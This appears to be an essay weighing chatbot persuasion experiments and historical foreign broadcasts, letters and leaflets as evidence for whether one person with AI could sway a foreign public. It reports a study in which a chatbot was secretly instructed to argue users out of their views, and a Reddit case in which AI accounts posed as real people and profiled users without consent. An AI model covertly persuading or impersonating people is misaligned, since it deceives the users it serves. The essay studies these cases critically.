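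This is a serious problem for an honest private persuader. Suppose the woman in Lisbon has a chatbot answer the Russians who write back to her, and it makes 37 claims in each conversation. If 19% are inaccurate, as in the 2025 experiments, each Russian reads about seven inaccurate claims under her name. She can't read Russian, so she would need a second system or a Russian speaker to catch them. She could have the chatbot make fewer claims and check each one, but the experiments suggest it would then persuade fewer people.

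### An AI from a rival country

*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested in April 2026 whether people discount what a foreign AI tells them. A survey company selected American participants to match the country's population by age, sex and ethnicity, and the final sample was 403 people.

Each participant rated their agreement with one of two statements, either that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. Half then read a description of a new chatbot called "DiscoveryAI" from an American company, and half read about "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one. They answered questions about how much they trusted the chatbot, then debated the statement with it for three rounds. The chatbot argued against whatever position they held. Both chatbots were OpenAI's GPT-4o, so only the descriptions could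 cause a difference between the groups.

On a scale where 100 is the position the chatbot argued for, participants moved from 25.4 to 35.8 on average. The label made no detectable difference to how far they moved.

The label did affect trust before the debate. Participants rated the Chinese model about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on "human-like trust", meaning belief in its honesty and good intentions. They rated the two models equally competent, and after the debate they rated them about equally objective. Liu and colleagues suggest that people treated the chatbot as a tool and judged its arguments separately from its maker's motives.

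Across 1,209 messages, participants conceded points at about the same rate to the chatbot labelled American and the one labelled Chinese. Only ten messages insulted the AI or its origin, four in the American group and six in the Chinese. People who scored high on collective narcissism, an inflated and touchy pride in one's own nation, changed their opinions less than others, but they resisted the American-labelled chatbot just as much as the Chinese-labelled one.

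Liu and colleagues conclude that labels of origin may only weakly protect people against foreign influence through chatbots. This is encouraging for people who openly try to persuade a foreign population, because admitting that they are foreign might reduce their persuasiveness very little. I would not rely heavily on this finding.

The study had no control group, so some of the 10-point shift might have happened without any persuasion. The comparison between labels doesn't have this problem, but it was imprecise. Liu and colleagues could rule out only differences larger than 0.28 standard deviations, or roughly 5 points, which is half the whole shift. They could easily have missed an effect if the Chinese label made the chatbot 2 or 3 points less persuasive. They also excluded 40 people who failed questions about what they had just read, including the chatbot's name and country, so the result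 applies to people who had noticed the label.

The test was also mild, since participants came from one country and had three short exchanges with a polite chatbot, and China had no obvious stake in either topic. Liu and colleagues say that a label might have more effect if the AI argued for something its country stood to gain from, such as a position on Taiwan or trade. They also contrast their result with an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, who found that chatbots persuade people less when people think the chatbots have a partisan bias.

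The label described the company that made the AI, and a company is very different from a foreign person with a cause. The Russians who hear from the woman in Lisbon know she is a foreigner who wants them to oppose a war their own government is fighting, so they have much more reason to ask about her motives than the Americans had to ask about ZhengheAI's. Experiments on endorsements by foreign people and governments are closer to her case.

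### From paid participants to strangers

Nearly all these participants had agreed, for money, to discuss a political question with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to find out what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an app much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they divided 3,160 people at random into three groups for a further eight weeks:

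- One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- A control group had the ordinary chatbot throughout.
- The third group also had the ordinary chatbot, but ended with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Velez and colleagues counted how many people supported a basic income of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved that share by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On an average of three questions, a more sensitive measure, the hidden persuasion had a small, just detectable effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

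Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations with the hidden persuader, even though the researchers had chosen a subject that touches on jobs and money and added app features that steered people towards economic topics. Four in ten of the hidden persuader's users never saw it mentioned. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation against 212 in the open chat. The opinions of people who did receive the argument moved by an estimated 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in the open chat.

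Timing probably explains some of the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect straight afterwards. But it can't explain most of it, because even among users who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the hidden effect was less than a third of the open one.

This experiment is more like an AI company steering its own customers than a foreigner writing to strangers. The company's customers come back every day, while the foreigner first has to get people's attention and then bring them to the subject, so the 21-point figure is a very poor guide to what the foreigner would achieve. Velez and colleagues also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and the participants knew they were in a study.

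The experiment also weakens the practical case for hiding a chatbot's intent to persuade. The open chatbot persuaded participants even though they could easily tell what it was trying to do. The hidden one made users slightly more likely to call the app biased and less willing to keep using it. Similarly, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or as an AI.

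Fake locals might gain more from their disguise, since they try to show that many neighbours hold a view. The closest thing to a field test of them took place on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum Olejnik used for his characters. Researchers secretly ran AI accounts there that posed as people with particular social identities, and profiled users without consent. They told the moderators only after the experiment ended, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the tactics in the accounts' comments, such as the identities they claimed, but this can't establish how many minds the accounts changed.

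Unsolicited contact may also put people off before any argument starts. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine hearing from a political campaign they disagreed with, through either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. It reports that people reacted more negatively when the campaign was trying to persuade them, and more negatively to a chatbot than to a human. Reactions to an imagined message are weak evidence of how people would treat a real one, but paid experiments don't measure this reaction at all.

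### What it costs to persuade one person

Chen and colleagues' study of American voters gives the most detailed published estimate of what an AI persuader costs. They first ran an experiment with 5,198 people on whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. A conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support by about 13 points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher making the case was equally persuasive.

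They then worked out what it costs to get somebody into a conversation. They spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat with an AI, and got 55 conversations. Including about 5 cents for running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. If a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 points, it takes 20 of them to persuade one person, which costs about $74. They did the same calculation for advertisements that offered people $1 to chat, and for Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

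For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading people with YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. They assumed that a video has only 1% of its experimental effect in the real world, because people in experiments have to pay attention. This was the lowest guess from a group of twelve academics and campaign professionals, whose median guess was 14%. For the chatbot, they assumed that the real-world effect would be as large as the experimental one.

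The comparison depends almost entirely on this difference. The last column applies the median guess of 14% to every method.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Published cost per person persuaded | Cost if 14% of the effect survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 | about $530 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 | about $380 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | about $340 |
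| Video, YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | about $7 |

Cutting the chatbot's effect to 14% probably underestimates it for people who answered an advertisement because they wanted to talk. Keeping the full effect overestimates it, since Chen and colleagues noticed from the transcripts that people on Prolific were more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. The published figures therefore don't establish that chatbots are cheaper than advertisements, and advertisements could easily turn out to be cheaper in a fair comparison.

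Few people took up the offer to chat. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing it to 130 million Americans would produce about 57,000 votes, or one for every 2,300 people who saw it. They think this may be too high, because the advertisements came from a university and people respond more readily to universities than to other senders. An unknown foreigner would presumably get fewer responses.

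These estimates date from early 2025, and newer models are more persuasive, which would lower the cost per person persuaded. A cheaper model would hardly help, since running it accounted for only about 5 cents of the $3.68. Almost all the money was spent on finding people willing to talk. A private speaker who already had willing readers, perhaps through a newspaper article or friends in the country, would pay only for the model, or about $1 per person persuaded with the full 5-point effect.

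## What foreign radio and television did to opinions

Most of the chatbot experiments measured how far a short conversation moved paid participants, whereas foreign broadcasters' audiences tuned in by choice, often for years. Hills, distance and conditions in the upper atmosphere kept some signals out of some places but not others, which has let researchers separate the effect of the broadcasts from existing differences between people who listened and people who didn't. Broadcasts did change votes and attitudes, but in several cases in a direction the broadcaster would not have chosen.

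### How Radio Free Europe counted its listeners

Radio Free Europe could not send interviewers into the countries it broadcast to, so it questioned their citizens when they travelled to the West. Between the early 1960s and 1989 it interviewed more than 100,000 of them, according to the Hoover Institution's *Cold War Broadcasting Impact*, a report on a 2004 conference. Ripka's *Knowledge production regarding public opinion at RFE* describes the largest interviewing operation, which Helmut Aigner ran in Austria with tens of thousands of respondents.

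In 1989 the station concluded that 53% of adults in eastern Europe listened to its programmes. Macrea-Toma (2024) notes in *More than "Soul Catchers"* that historians from the region have used such findings to argue that Western ideas of freedom, spread partly by radio, helped bring down communism.

The 53% may be too high. People whom a communist government allowed to travel were hardly typical, and the interviewers often met them in informal and precarious settings. According to Ioana Macrea-Toma's article in the *Journal of Cold War Studies* (Blinken OSA Archivum, 2024), analysts had to combine fragments of data, and the results often didn't match local conditions. Travellers also had reason to be careful about what they said. Mieczysław Lach, a communist agent, worked in the research department until 1974, when he returned to Poland with dozens of documents, photographs and tapes.

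Lorand Szalay, a communication researcher who assessed the surveys for a US Senate committee, considered the method generally reliable if analysts weighted the answers by demographic group, education and occupation. But those weights can't correct for political differences between travellers and people of the same age and education who stayed at home.

Secret polls by Poland's communist government provide a partial check on Radio Free Europe's audience estimates. They put the station's audience at about 20% of adults in 1976, 31% in 1979 and 53% in 1981, when the Solidarity trade union was challenging the government. The station's own estimate was 40% to 50% for most of the period since the early 1960s. In the 1980s the government's pollsters recalculated their results to make the audience look smaller, evidently to please the party. Even so, their figures for the Solidarity years show that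 about half the country was listening. Estimates for wartime Germany differ far more. *Bombs, Broadcasts, and Betrayal at the Home Front* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2016) reports that the Gestapo estimated the BBC's German audience at 1 million, and the BBC at 10 to 15 million.

Even a perfect count of listeners would not show persuasion, because people who already agreed with the broadcasts may have been more likely to tune in. Radio Liberty interviewed more than 50,000 Soviet travellers and sorted them by political outlook. Those it classed as "liberals" listened most, moderates less, and conservatives and hardliners much less.

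R. Eugene Parta, who worked on this research, accepts the point in *Some Observations on the Impact of Western Broadcasting to the USSR* (2007). He writes that before the reforms of the late 1980s, Western radio may have done little more than reinforce the views of the one in eight urban adults who were already highly critical. He thinks it did more for the 30% he classes as moderates, by giving them information without which they might never have started to doubt the system. That is plausible, but the surveys can't test it. W. W. Marsh of Radio Free Europe, whom Ripka quotes, said of the station's own surveys, "I didn't use that as a barometer of our effectiveness".

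People also tuned in for reasons unrelated to politics. In city surveys by the Soviet Academy of Sciences, 69% of listeners to foreign radio said they were interested in music, 45% in international news and 38% in news of their own country. The travellers Radio Liberty surveyed said they listened mainly for information. Age may explain the difference, because young people liked the music most and rarely got to travel.

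### Votes that moved towards the broadcaster

Radio Liberty reached Russia by shortwave, which covers long distances by bouncing off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. Because the ionosphere varies, some districts received the station better than others for reasons unrelated to politics. *Essays on political economy* (Garcia-Arenas, 2016) used this variation to study Russia's first presidential election, in 1991. Boris Yeltsin did better, and the communists did worse, in districts with better reception. Placebo tests, which repeat a comparison where the broadcasts should have had no effect, supported the result.

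This is the best evidence that a Cold War station changed votes in the way its founders hoped. The published summaries give the direction of the effect but not its size, so a persuasion rate can't be calculated from them. Reception also measures who could have listened, and many who could did not. The station had unusually favourable conditions in 1991. The Soviet Union had stopped jamming it in late 1988, and weekly listening had roughly doubled as a result, according to Parta's *Who Were the Listeners and What Did They Hear?*. Russians were also choosing a president for the first time, so many probably had no settled voting habits.

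Russian television in Ukraine is closer to what people now mean by foreign propaganda. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, compared places that received Russia's analogue television signal with places that did not. In the presidential and parliamentary elections of 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, the signal substantially increased the vote for parties and candidates with a pro-Russian agenda. They attribute this mainly to changed minds and found little sign that it came from higher turnout among pro-Russian voters.

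Although the average does not show it, Russian television pushed people on both sides of Ukrainian politics further towards the extremes, as Peisakhin and Rozenas explain in *When does Russian propaganda work*. Whether it changed viewers' minds depended heavily on how inclined they already were to believe it. Peisakhin argues in Hromadske's *This Is What Russian Propaganda Really Does To People* that heavily biased coverage tends to entrench existing divisions more than it wins converts.

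An analogue signal fades with distance, so the comparison mostly describes people living fairly near Russia, where more people speak Russian and have ties across the border. A similar signal would probably have won fewer votes in western Ukraine, and might have lost some.

### West German television and the contented East Germans

*Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) found that West German television increased East Germans' support for their government. Before 1989, many scholars had assumed that it was undermining the government by showing people how much better life was in the West.

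Most of East Germany could receive West German television, but hills and distance cut off much of the Dresden district in the south-east. Kern and Hainmueller used this difference in reception and a survey that an East German youth research institute ran between November 1988 and February 1989. The survey became available to researchers after reunification. Its 3,564 respondents were mostly teenagers and young adults. In the Dresden district, 64% never watched West German television. In the seven other districts surveyed, only 2% never watched it, and 65% watched it every day.

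The institute had asked people how far they agreed, on a four-point scale, that they were convinced of Marxism-Leninism, felt closely attached to East Germany, and thought that those in power acted in line with their own views. People who watched West German television gave slightly less loyal answers than people who did not, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. This comparison suffers from self-selection, because people who disliked the regime had more reason to watch. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared districts, using this basic calculation:

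effect = (sW − sD) / (wW − wD)

W stands for the districts with West German television and D for Dresden, s is average support for the regime, and w is the share of people who watched. Some people in Dresden did watch, so the difference in support between districts is smaller than the effect on a viewer. Dividing by the difference in viewing corrects for this, as in the first fraction of the persuasion rate. The result describes people whose viewing depended on having a signal, about 62% of respondents.

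On all three questions, West German television made people more supportive of the regime. After adjusting for age, sex, parents' occupations and other factors, Kern and Hainmueller estimate the increase at 11% to 15%. They measured an average score, not the share of people who hold an opinion, so their results don't give a persuasion rate.

Exit visa applications are consistent with the survey results. East Germans could apply to emigrate, but they risked losing their jobs. In the Dresden district between 1985 and 1988, counties without West German television averaged 6.03 new applications a year per 1,000 residents, compared with 2.82 in counties with full or partial reception.

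The government noticed that foreign television could improve people's opinions of the regime. In the town of Weissenberg, residents illegally installed a satellite dish. When the authorities ordered them to remove it, the mayor and local party officials objected, reporting that people had become more positive about the regime and had withdrawn all their applications for exit visas. In August 1988 the country's leaders lifted most restrictions on private dishes.

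Kern and Hainmueller attribute the result to entertainment. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas or clubs, and an evening of Western films and shows made life there more bearable. Respondents with access to Western television were 0.40 points more satisfied, on a five-point scale, with their options for spending free time. An alternative explanation is that news about crime and unemployment in West Germany put viewers off capitalism. Viewers did feel slightly less attached to West Germany, but this effect was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

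People in Dresden knew that most of the country could watch West German television, and many complained to the authorities that they could not. Some of the difference in support may therefore reflect resentment in Dresden rather than contentment among viewers elsewhere. The survey also covered only young people. Kern and Hainmueller did get similar results from a 1984 survey and from Greifswald, a north-eastern town with equally poor reception, so something peculiar to Dresden is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Any contentment television produced did not save the government, which lost control of its border nine months after the survey ended.

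### Serbian radio and the angry Croats

Serbian public radio had the opposite effect on its foreign listeners. Serbia and Croatia fought a war from 1991 to 1995, and the Serbian stations still promoted Serbian nationalism a decade later. They broadcast for Serbs, but the signal reached Croatia, where people could understand it because the two languages are about as similar as British and American English.

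For *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (2011), DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues took a portable radio to 139 Croatian villages near the Serbian border and picked up at least one Serbian public station in 16 of them. In the 2007 parliamentary election, extreme Croatian nationalist parties had a vote share 2.6 percentage points higher in the villages with reception, after adjusting for other differences. That was an increase of more than a third over their share elsewhere, which was about 7%. The moderate nationalist party lost votes. Graffiti such as "Kill a Serb" was roughly twice as common in the villages with reception.

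About three-quarters of the people questioned in villages with a signal listened to Serbian radio at least sometimes. Those who did tended to like Serbian music, including singers whom Croatia kept out of public venues. Most probably tuned in for the music rather than for Serbian nationalism, but they heard the politics as well.

DellaVigna and colleagues calculated a persuasion rate with a version of the formula adapted to elections:

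f = (vT − vC) / (eT − eC) × t / (1 − v0 × t0)

The symbol v is the extreme nationalists' share of the vote, e is the share of people who listen to Serbian radio, and t is turnout. Villages with reception are T and villages without are C, and 0 marks what would have happened with no Serbian radio at all. Turnout converts a share of votes into a share of everyone who could vote. Their own calculation uses a vote difference of 2.26 points, slightly below the main estimate, along with turnout of 56.2% and a 31.3-point difference in listening:

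f = (0.0226 × 0.562) / (0.313 × 0.943) = 0.043

Serbian radio persuaded about 4 in every 100 listeners who would not otherwise have voted for the extreme nationalists to do so. The main estimate of 2.6 percentage points gives about 5%, and a second method based on calculated signal strength gives 2.7%. All three are well below the 11.6% for Fox News in the United States.

The listening figures come from street interviews with only 70 people in nine villages, so the persuasion rate is rough. The vote difference is based on 16 villages with reception. DellaVigna and colleagues found no effect in the 2003 election in the villages they had visited, perhaps because some transmitters were still under repair and many refugees had not come home. The 2011 results, however, resembled those of 2007. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no effect on nationalist voting. That makes it less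 likely that villages with good reception were more nationalist to begin with.

A laboratory experiment supports the idea that the content caused the anger. Croatian students heard a short mix of news and songs. One group heard only Croatian material, while the others also heard either an independent Serbian station or Serbian public radio. None of the news mentioned the war, but one of the public radio songs praised a Serbian paramilitary commander accused of war crimes. Students who heard public radio became the most hostile to Serbs, and those who heard the independent station became somewhat hostile. Hearing any Serbian radio seems to have increased hostility, and the nationalist content increased it further.

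Serbian radio caused a backlash among Croats who heard it, making them more hostile to Serbs. But its broadcasters were not trying to win over Croats, so the result is weak evidence of what a foreigner who was trying might achieve. It is more relevant to anyone whose messages will reach people they were not meant for.

### The BBC in occupied Europe

Some broadcasts changed what people did without changing their opinions. During the German occupation of Italy from 1943 to 1945, the BBC's Italian service, known as Radio Londra, broadcast news and encouragement to the public and coded messages to the partisans. From phrases that meant nothing to other listeners, a resistance group could learn that an airdrop was coming or that an operation had been cancelled.

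Sunspots affected how well each town could receive the BBC from month to month. Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues (2020), in *War of the Waves*, simulated the signal and compared its strength with the number of violent attacks by Nazi and Fascist forces in response to resistance. A fairly ordinary increase in signal strength (one standard deviation) raised the number of attacks by almost three times the monthly average.

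Gagliarducci and colleagues argue that the BBC did this by coordinating people who were already fighting. Better reception had an effect only in the same month, which is hard to explain if listeners had gradually changed their minds. The effect was strongest just before the Allies liberated a city, when instructions were most useful. Two other stations in Italy broadcast mainly propaganda, one for the Fascists and one for the Allies, and neither had a detectable effect. Towns with better BBC reception over the whole war did not vote differently in 1946, although Gagliarducci and colleagues consider this comparison less reliable.

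No monthly record exists of what the partisans did in each town, so Gagliarducci and colleagues used attacks by the occupiers as a stand-in for resistance. These attacks could have risen for other reasons, such as the occupiers taking more notice of the same resistance. Italians faced the reprisals for the resistance the BBC encouraged, while the broadcasters were safe in London.

Adena and colleagues used 640 treason cases from Germany between 1943 and 1945, with almost 2,000 defendants. They conclude that BBC reception increased resistance, but the estimate is only marginally significant, and only when the analysis adjusts for the Nazi share of each district's vote in 1933. Their presentation contradicts itself on whether BBC reception strengthened or weakened the effect of bombing on resistance. Gagliarducci and colleagues, summarising a later version of the study, say that it strengthened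 the effect. Nazi courts could also treat listening to the BBC as treason, so places with good reception could have had more treason cases even if nobody's loyalty had changed.

Foreign broadcasts also helped people coordinate in peacetime. When workers in East Berlin went on strike in 1953, RIAS, an American station in the city, broadcast the news to the rest of East Germany. The news helped the demonstrations spread, though East German intelligence admitted that RIAS had not incited the unrest, according to the Hoover Institution's report.

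### Why the results differ

The audience's existing beliefs are the best-supported explanation for why the effects of foreign broadcasts varied. Russian television moved Ukrainians in different directions depending on their politics. Serbian radio had less effect in the Croatian villages that had suffered most in the war, probably because people there already felt strongly and their opinions could change less. Western radio attracted Soviet citizens who were already critical, but even they could reject its message when they felt threatened. During the Polish crisis of 1980 and 1981, Soviet media turned the Soviet public against Solidarity, and Western stations had trouble persuading them otherwise.

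Entertainment probably calms people when it is a pleasant change from their lives and provokes them when it reminds them of an enemy. It calmed the East Germans, but some of the songs in the Croatian study were themselves offensive to Croats. In both countries, entertainment also drew in people who would never have tuned in for politics.

The effect of habitual exposure is harder to assess. People in the Croatian border region typically had the radio on for about 250 minutes a day, and most young East Germans who could receive West German television watched it daily. Within the Dresden district, counties with partial reception had exit visa rates between those of counties with full reception and counties with none, which suggests that more exposure had more effect. But no study separated the effect of years of listening from that of recent listening, and the Italian results and the laboratory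 experiment show that some effects do not require long exposure.

Language and trust helped stations keep listeners. Some of Radio Liberty's first broadcasters were exiles who openly hated the Soviet government, and one of them pronounced Khrushchev's name with a sneer. The station later toned this down and spoke of "our country", because its managers thought that ordinary Soviet listeners were proud of defeating Germany and that open propaganda would repel them. But trust did not guarantee influence. Eugeniusz Smolar, who worked for the BBC's Polish service, told the 2004 conference that eastern Europeans trusted the BBC most and often used it to check Radio Free Europe's news, but that its detachment made it poor at bringing about change. He recalled that many Poles in the 1960s assumed the truth lay somewhere between Radio Free Europe and their own government's propaganda.

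Censorship at home gave foreign stations much of their value. Listening in the Soviet Union rose during the war in Afghanistan and after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, when people wanted news their own media withheld. The Soviet government thought the broadcasts important enough to build about 3,000 transmitters to jam some 150 Western ones.

The Soviet government also improved its own media to compete. Parta points to the domestic station Mayak, which began mixing news with popular music in 1964, and to a new television news programme in 1968. Natural experiments that compare places with and without a foreign signal would miss this kind of influence, because a government that loosens its media everywhere changes both. The same problem arises when listeners tell friends in the next town what they heard. The studies may therefore understate broadcasting's effect on whole countries, but nobody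 has measured by how much.

### From a station to one person with AI

To conclude from these broadcasts that a private person with AI could sway a foreign public, one has to accept several premises:

1. *Foreign messages can change what people in another country think or do.* This holds. The Croatian, East German and Ukrainian studies each found effects on votes or attitudes that self-selection does not explain.

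2. *The messages worked by persuading people.* This holds only in some cases. Persuasion is the likeliest explanation for the votes in Ukraine and probably in Russia. The BBC in Italy mostly gave instructions to people who were already fighting, and West German television mostly entertained.

3. *People moved in the direction the speaker wanted.* This fails as a general rule. It was true on average in Russia in 1991 and Ukraine in 2014, but Serbian radio made Croats more hostile to Serbs, and West German television helped a government that West Germany opposed.

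4. *One person with AI can produce comparable material.* This mostly holds for written news and argument. It is weaker for the popular songs and television series that attracted much of the audience. Radio Free Europe's Polish staff could also speak as Poles, and an open foreign speaker can't do that honestly.

5. *That person can keep an audience as a station did.* This fails. The stations had strong transmitters and people who came back every day for years, while most AI-written campaigns on record struggled to find readers. Repetition may matter a great deal, since most of the effect of a single AI conversation fades within months.

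6. *The audience will trust a stranger as much as it trusted a station.* This has no support from the broadcasting studies, since stations like the BBC built their reputations over years. The American experiment with a chatbot labelled Chinese was a much milder test than a stranger's unexpected letter about a war.

7. *The audience has few other sources of information.* This fails in most countries today, where a foreign message competes with an enormous amount of other material. It is closer to true in heavily censored countries, but their censors also try to block private foreigners.

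The fifth premise is the biggest problem, because without an audience the others hardly matter. But an individual can use AI to find out why a particular reader disagrees and respond, which no station could do. In the British experiments, conversations persuaded people more than written messages did.

The woman in Lisbon had 1,000 readers, 500 of whom did not already agree with her. A persuasion rate of 4.3% would change about 20 votes among those 500. That rate comes from Croatians who had the radio on for hours a day, so a single letter would probably do less, and a good conversation might do more. The Croatian result also doesn't show that the 20 would move towards her side. Private people have sent letters, leaflets and text messages to strangers abroad for decades, and the records of those campaigns are closer to her situation than any radio station's.

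## Leaflets, letters and text messages to strangers abroad

In early 1948, Italian Americans wrote to relatives and friends in Italy, urging them to vote against the Communists in that April's parliamentary election. The Communists were running with the Socialists as the Popular Democratic Front, and their main opponents were Prime Minister Alcide De Gasperi's Christian Democrats. Historians disagree about how much the letters affected the result.

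### The letters to Italy

According to Miller's *Taking Off the Gloves* (1983), the idea began in Toledo, Ohio. It spread in late January after Generoso Pope, publisher of the New York daily *Il Progresso Italo-Americano*, started promoting it and provided sample letters for readers to copy. Other Italian-American newspapers and many Catholic dioceses joined in, and in April Pope added a telegram campaign.

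Officials in both countries soon got involved. In March the US National Security Council approved a plan that included letters from private citizens. The Italian Foreign Office asked for more mail, with open endorsements of the anti-Communist parties. In *The Ambassador in Italy (Dunn) to the Secretary of State*, Dunn (1948) listed the letters among the measures the American embassy had proposed or supported. A Sicilian who got a letter from a brother in New Jersey probably didn't know that both governments wanted such letters sent.

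Estimates of the number of letters vary widely. Luconi (2025), in *A Political Bridge over the Atlantic?*, puts it at more than a million. Schlafly (1976) estimates five million in *Connally's Project*, a column calling for a repeat of the campaign. Blum's *Italy, 1947-1948*, a scathing account of American intervention, gives ten million pieces of mail, but this includes printed circulars, posters and half a million picture postcards. Schlafly and Blum both had a reason to make the campaign look big.

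Some of the letters contained threats. Blum quotes a form letter warning that if the Communists won, "we won't send any more money to you, our relatives". Dunn lists a circular that an anti-Communist group sent to about 5,000 people in Italy who received American veterans' benefits, which said that a Communist government would put their payments in doubt. Threatening to cut off a family's income is closer to coercion than to persuasion, and a stranger in Lisbon who sends the family no money can't make that threat.

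The Christian Democrats won 48.5% of the vote, up from about 36% in 1946, and the Popular Democratic Front won 31%. Miller thinks the letters were probably the most effective private effort, but he attributes the victory to American economic aid, the Catholic Church and De Gasperi's skilful use of the fear of communism. Pedaliu (2018), in *The 18 April 1948 Italian election*, thinks the Vatican, the Christian Democrats and the Italian state probably mattered more than foreign intervention. Luconi, however, credits the letters with contributing to the Communist defeat. Mistry (2016), in *Re-thinking American intervention in the 1948 Italian election*, argues that historians have spent too much effort on whether the intervention worked. He is more interested in how the result convinced American officials that it had worked.

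No comparison group exists, and the letters arrived in the same weeks as food shipments, newsreels and a public threat from the US secretary of state to end aid. But a rough calculation suggests that the letters did not decide the election. Blum cites a 1949 poll in which 16% of Italians said they were in touch with relatives in the United States. About 9% of voters would have had to switch sides to erase the Christian Democrats' lead. To produce that lead alone, the letters would have had to change the votes of more than half of the Italians in touch with relatives there. The persuasion rates for Serbian radio and Fox News were about 4% and 12%. People may have passed letters around their villages, which would have increased the letters' effect, but probably not by enough to decide the election.

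In 1976 it again looked as if the Communists might win, and Washington encouraged a second letter-writing campaign. Schlafly reports that John Connally, a former governor of Texas, founded a group to persuade 25 million Italian Americans to write. Few did. Luconi explains that a new generation, born in the United States, had only loose ties to Italy. He also argues that many of the 1948 letter writers had adopted anti-communism mainly to win American support for restoring Italy's international standing, which it had regained by the 1970s. Meanwhile, Italian Communists were using the same method. Time's *Caro Pippo* describes local party offices handing out form letters for members to send to friends working elsewhere in Europe.

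AI would have helped the grandchildren of the people who wrote letters to Italy in 1948 with their Italian, but it would not have given them a reason to write or relatives there who cared what they thought.

### Leaflets and who picks them up

From 1951 to 1956 the Free Europe Committee, which ran Radio Free Europe, also sent leaflets by balloon into communist eastern Europe. Holt lists pushing Soviet power back to Russia's historic borders among the organisation's aims. The governments in Prague and Budapest protested against the balloons, which is evidence that the balloons arrived and annoyed officials, but not that they persuaded anybody. The committee suspended launches in the autumn of 1956, when Hungary rose against its government, and had not resumed them by March 1958. The CIA provided most of the committee's money, so the balloon campaign, like the radio station, was not a private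 effort.

Senders of leaflets usually don't know who finds them. The US Air Force had a similar problem when it commissioned Project Revere, a set of experiments that Stuart Dodd, a sociologist at the University of Washington, ran from 1951 to 1953. According to Dodd's account, quoted in Friedman's *Project Revere*, the Air Force told the researchers that it had dropped more than two billion leaflets "with very little firm knowledge of their effect".

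Dodd's team had aircraft drop leaflets on about 30 American communities, mostly in Washington State, and then sent interviewers to find out who had received the message. The most careful test took place in 1953 in eight towns of 1,015 to 1,800 people. The leaflet explained that an enemy bomber could knock out radios, telephones and newspapers, and asked people to mail back a postcard and pass on spare copies. The number dropped ranged from one leaflet for every four people in a town to 32 per person.

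Friedman's summary of the project's findings gives these figures for how many people the message reached:

| Leaflets per person | Share of people who got the message |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 4 | 32% |
| 16 | 55% |
| 32 | Little more than 55% |

Sixteen times as many leaflets reached about three times as many people. Sending a thousand AI-written messages to the same Russians would presumably bring diminishing returns too, and might well irritate them.

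Word of mouth added little in these towns. About half the people picked up a leaflet, about 6% heard the message from somebody else, and about a third never heard it. Elsewhere in the same summary, Friedman reports that more people will hear about a leaflet in conversation than will see it. This conflicts with those figures, perhaps because some of the other tests gave people a strong reason to talk. In Issaquah, for example, the researchers told 17% of residents a coffee company's slogan, then dropped leaflets containing half of it and promised a free pound of coffee to anyone who knew the whole slogan.

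The message also spread quickly and changed as it spread. About half of the people who ever learned it did so within three hours, and about 80% did by the end of the first day. In some cases only 1% of the original message survived after five people had passed it on. So a private persuader who relies on word of mouth to spread a leaflet or text should expect people to hear a simplified version, if they hear it at all.

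These were small, peaceful towns where reading a leaflet was legal and the message was uncontroversial. Otto Larsen warned in his 1954 report on the eight-town test that nobody knew how far the results applied elsewhere. People might talk more if their government withholds news they want, while fear of informers might make them talk less. For places with severe penalties, the project advised designing leaflets that would tempt children to pick them up and carry the message home, because the authorities restrain children less strictly. That might work, but the sender would be using children to take a risk for adults.

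### What defectors say about the balloons to North Korea

South Korean activists, many of them defectors from the North, have sent balloons carrying leaflets across the border for years. *Garbage, Balloons, and Korean Unification Values*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a government count of at least 20 million leaflets between 2008 and 2020. The balloons also carry money, Bibles, radios and flash drives of South Korean television dramas. In *Operation Truth and the Right to Information for North Koreans*, Bae (2026) reports that his own organisation's campaign has sent more than 450,000 leaflets and 10,360 flash drives. The launches have led to North Korean retaliation and a South Korean ban that a court struck down, but there is much less evidence about whether anybody reads the leaflets.

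Surveys of defectors provide the only broad figures. Connecticut Public (2013) reported one in which 66% of recent defectors said they had seen anti-regime leaflets or graffiti, compared with 73% in 2012 and 70% in 2011. These figures combine leaflets with graffiti, which people inside the country make, so they don't show how many respondents had seen a leaflet from a balloon, or how many had read or believed one.

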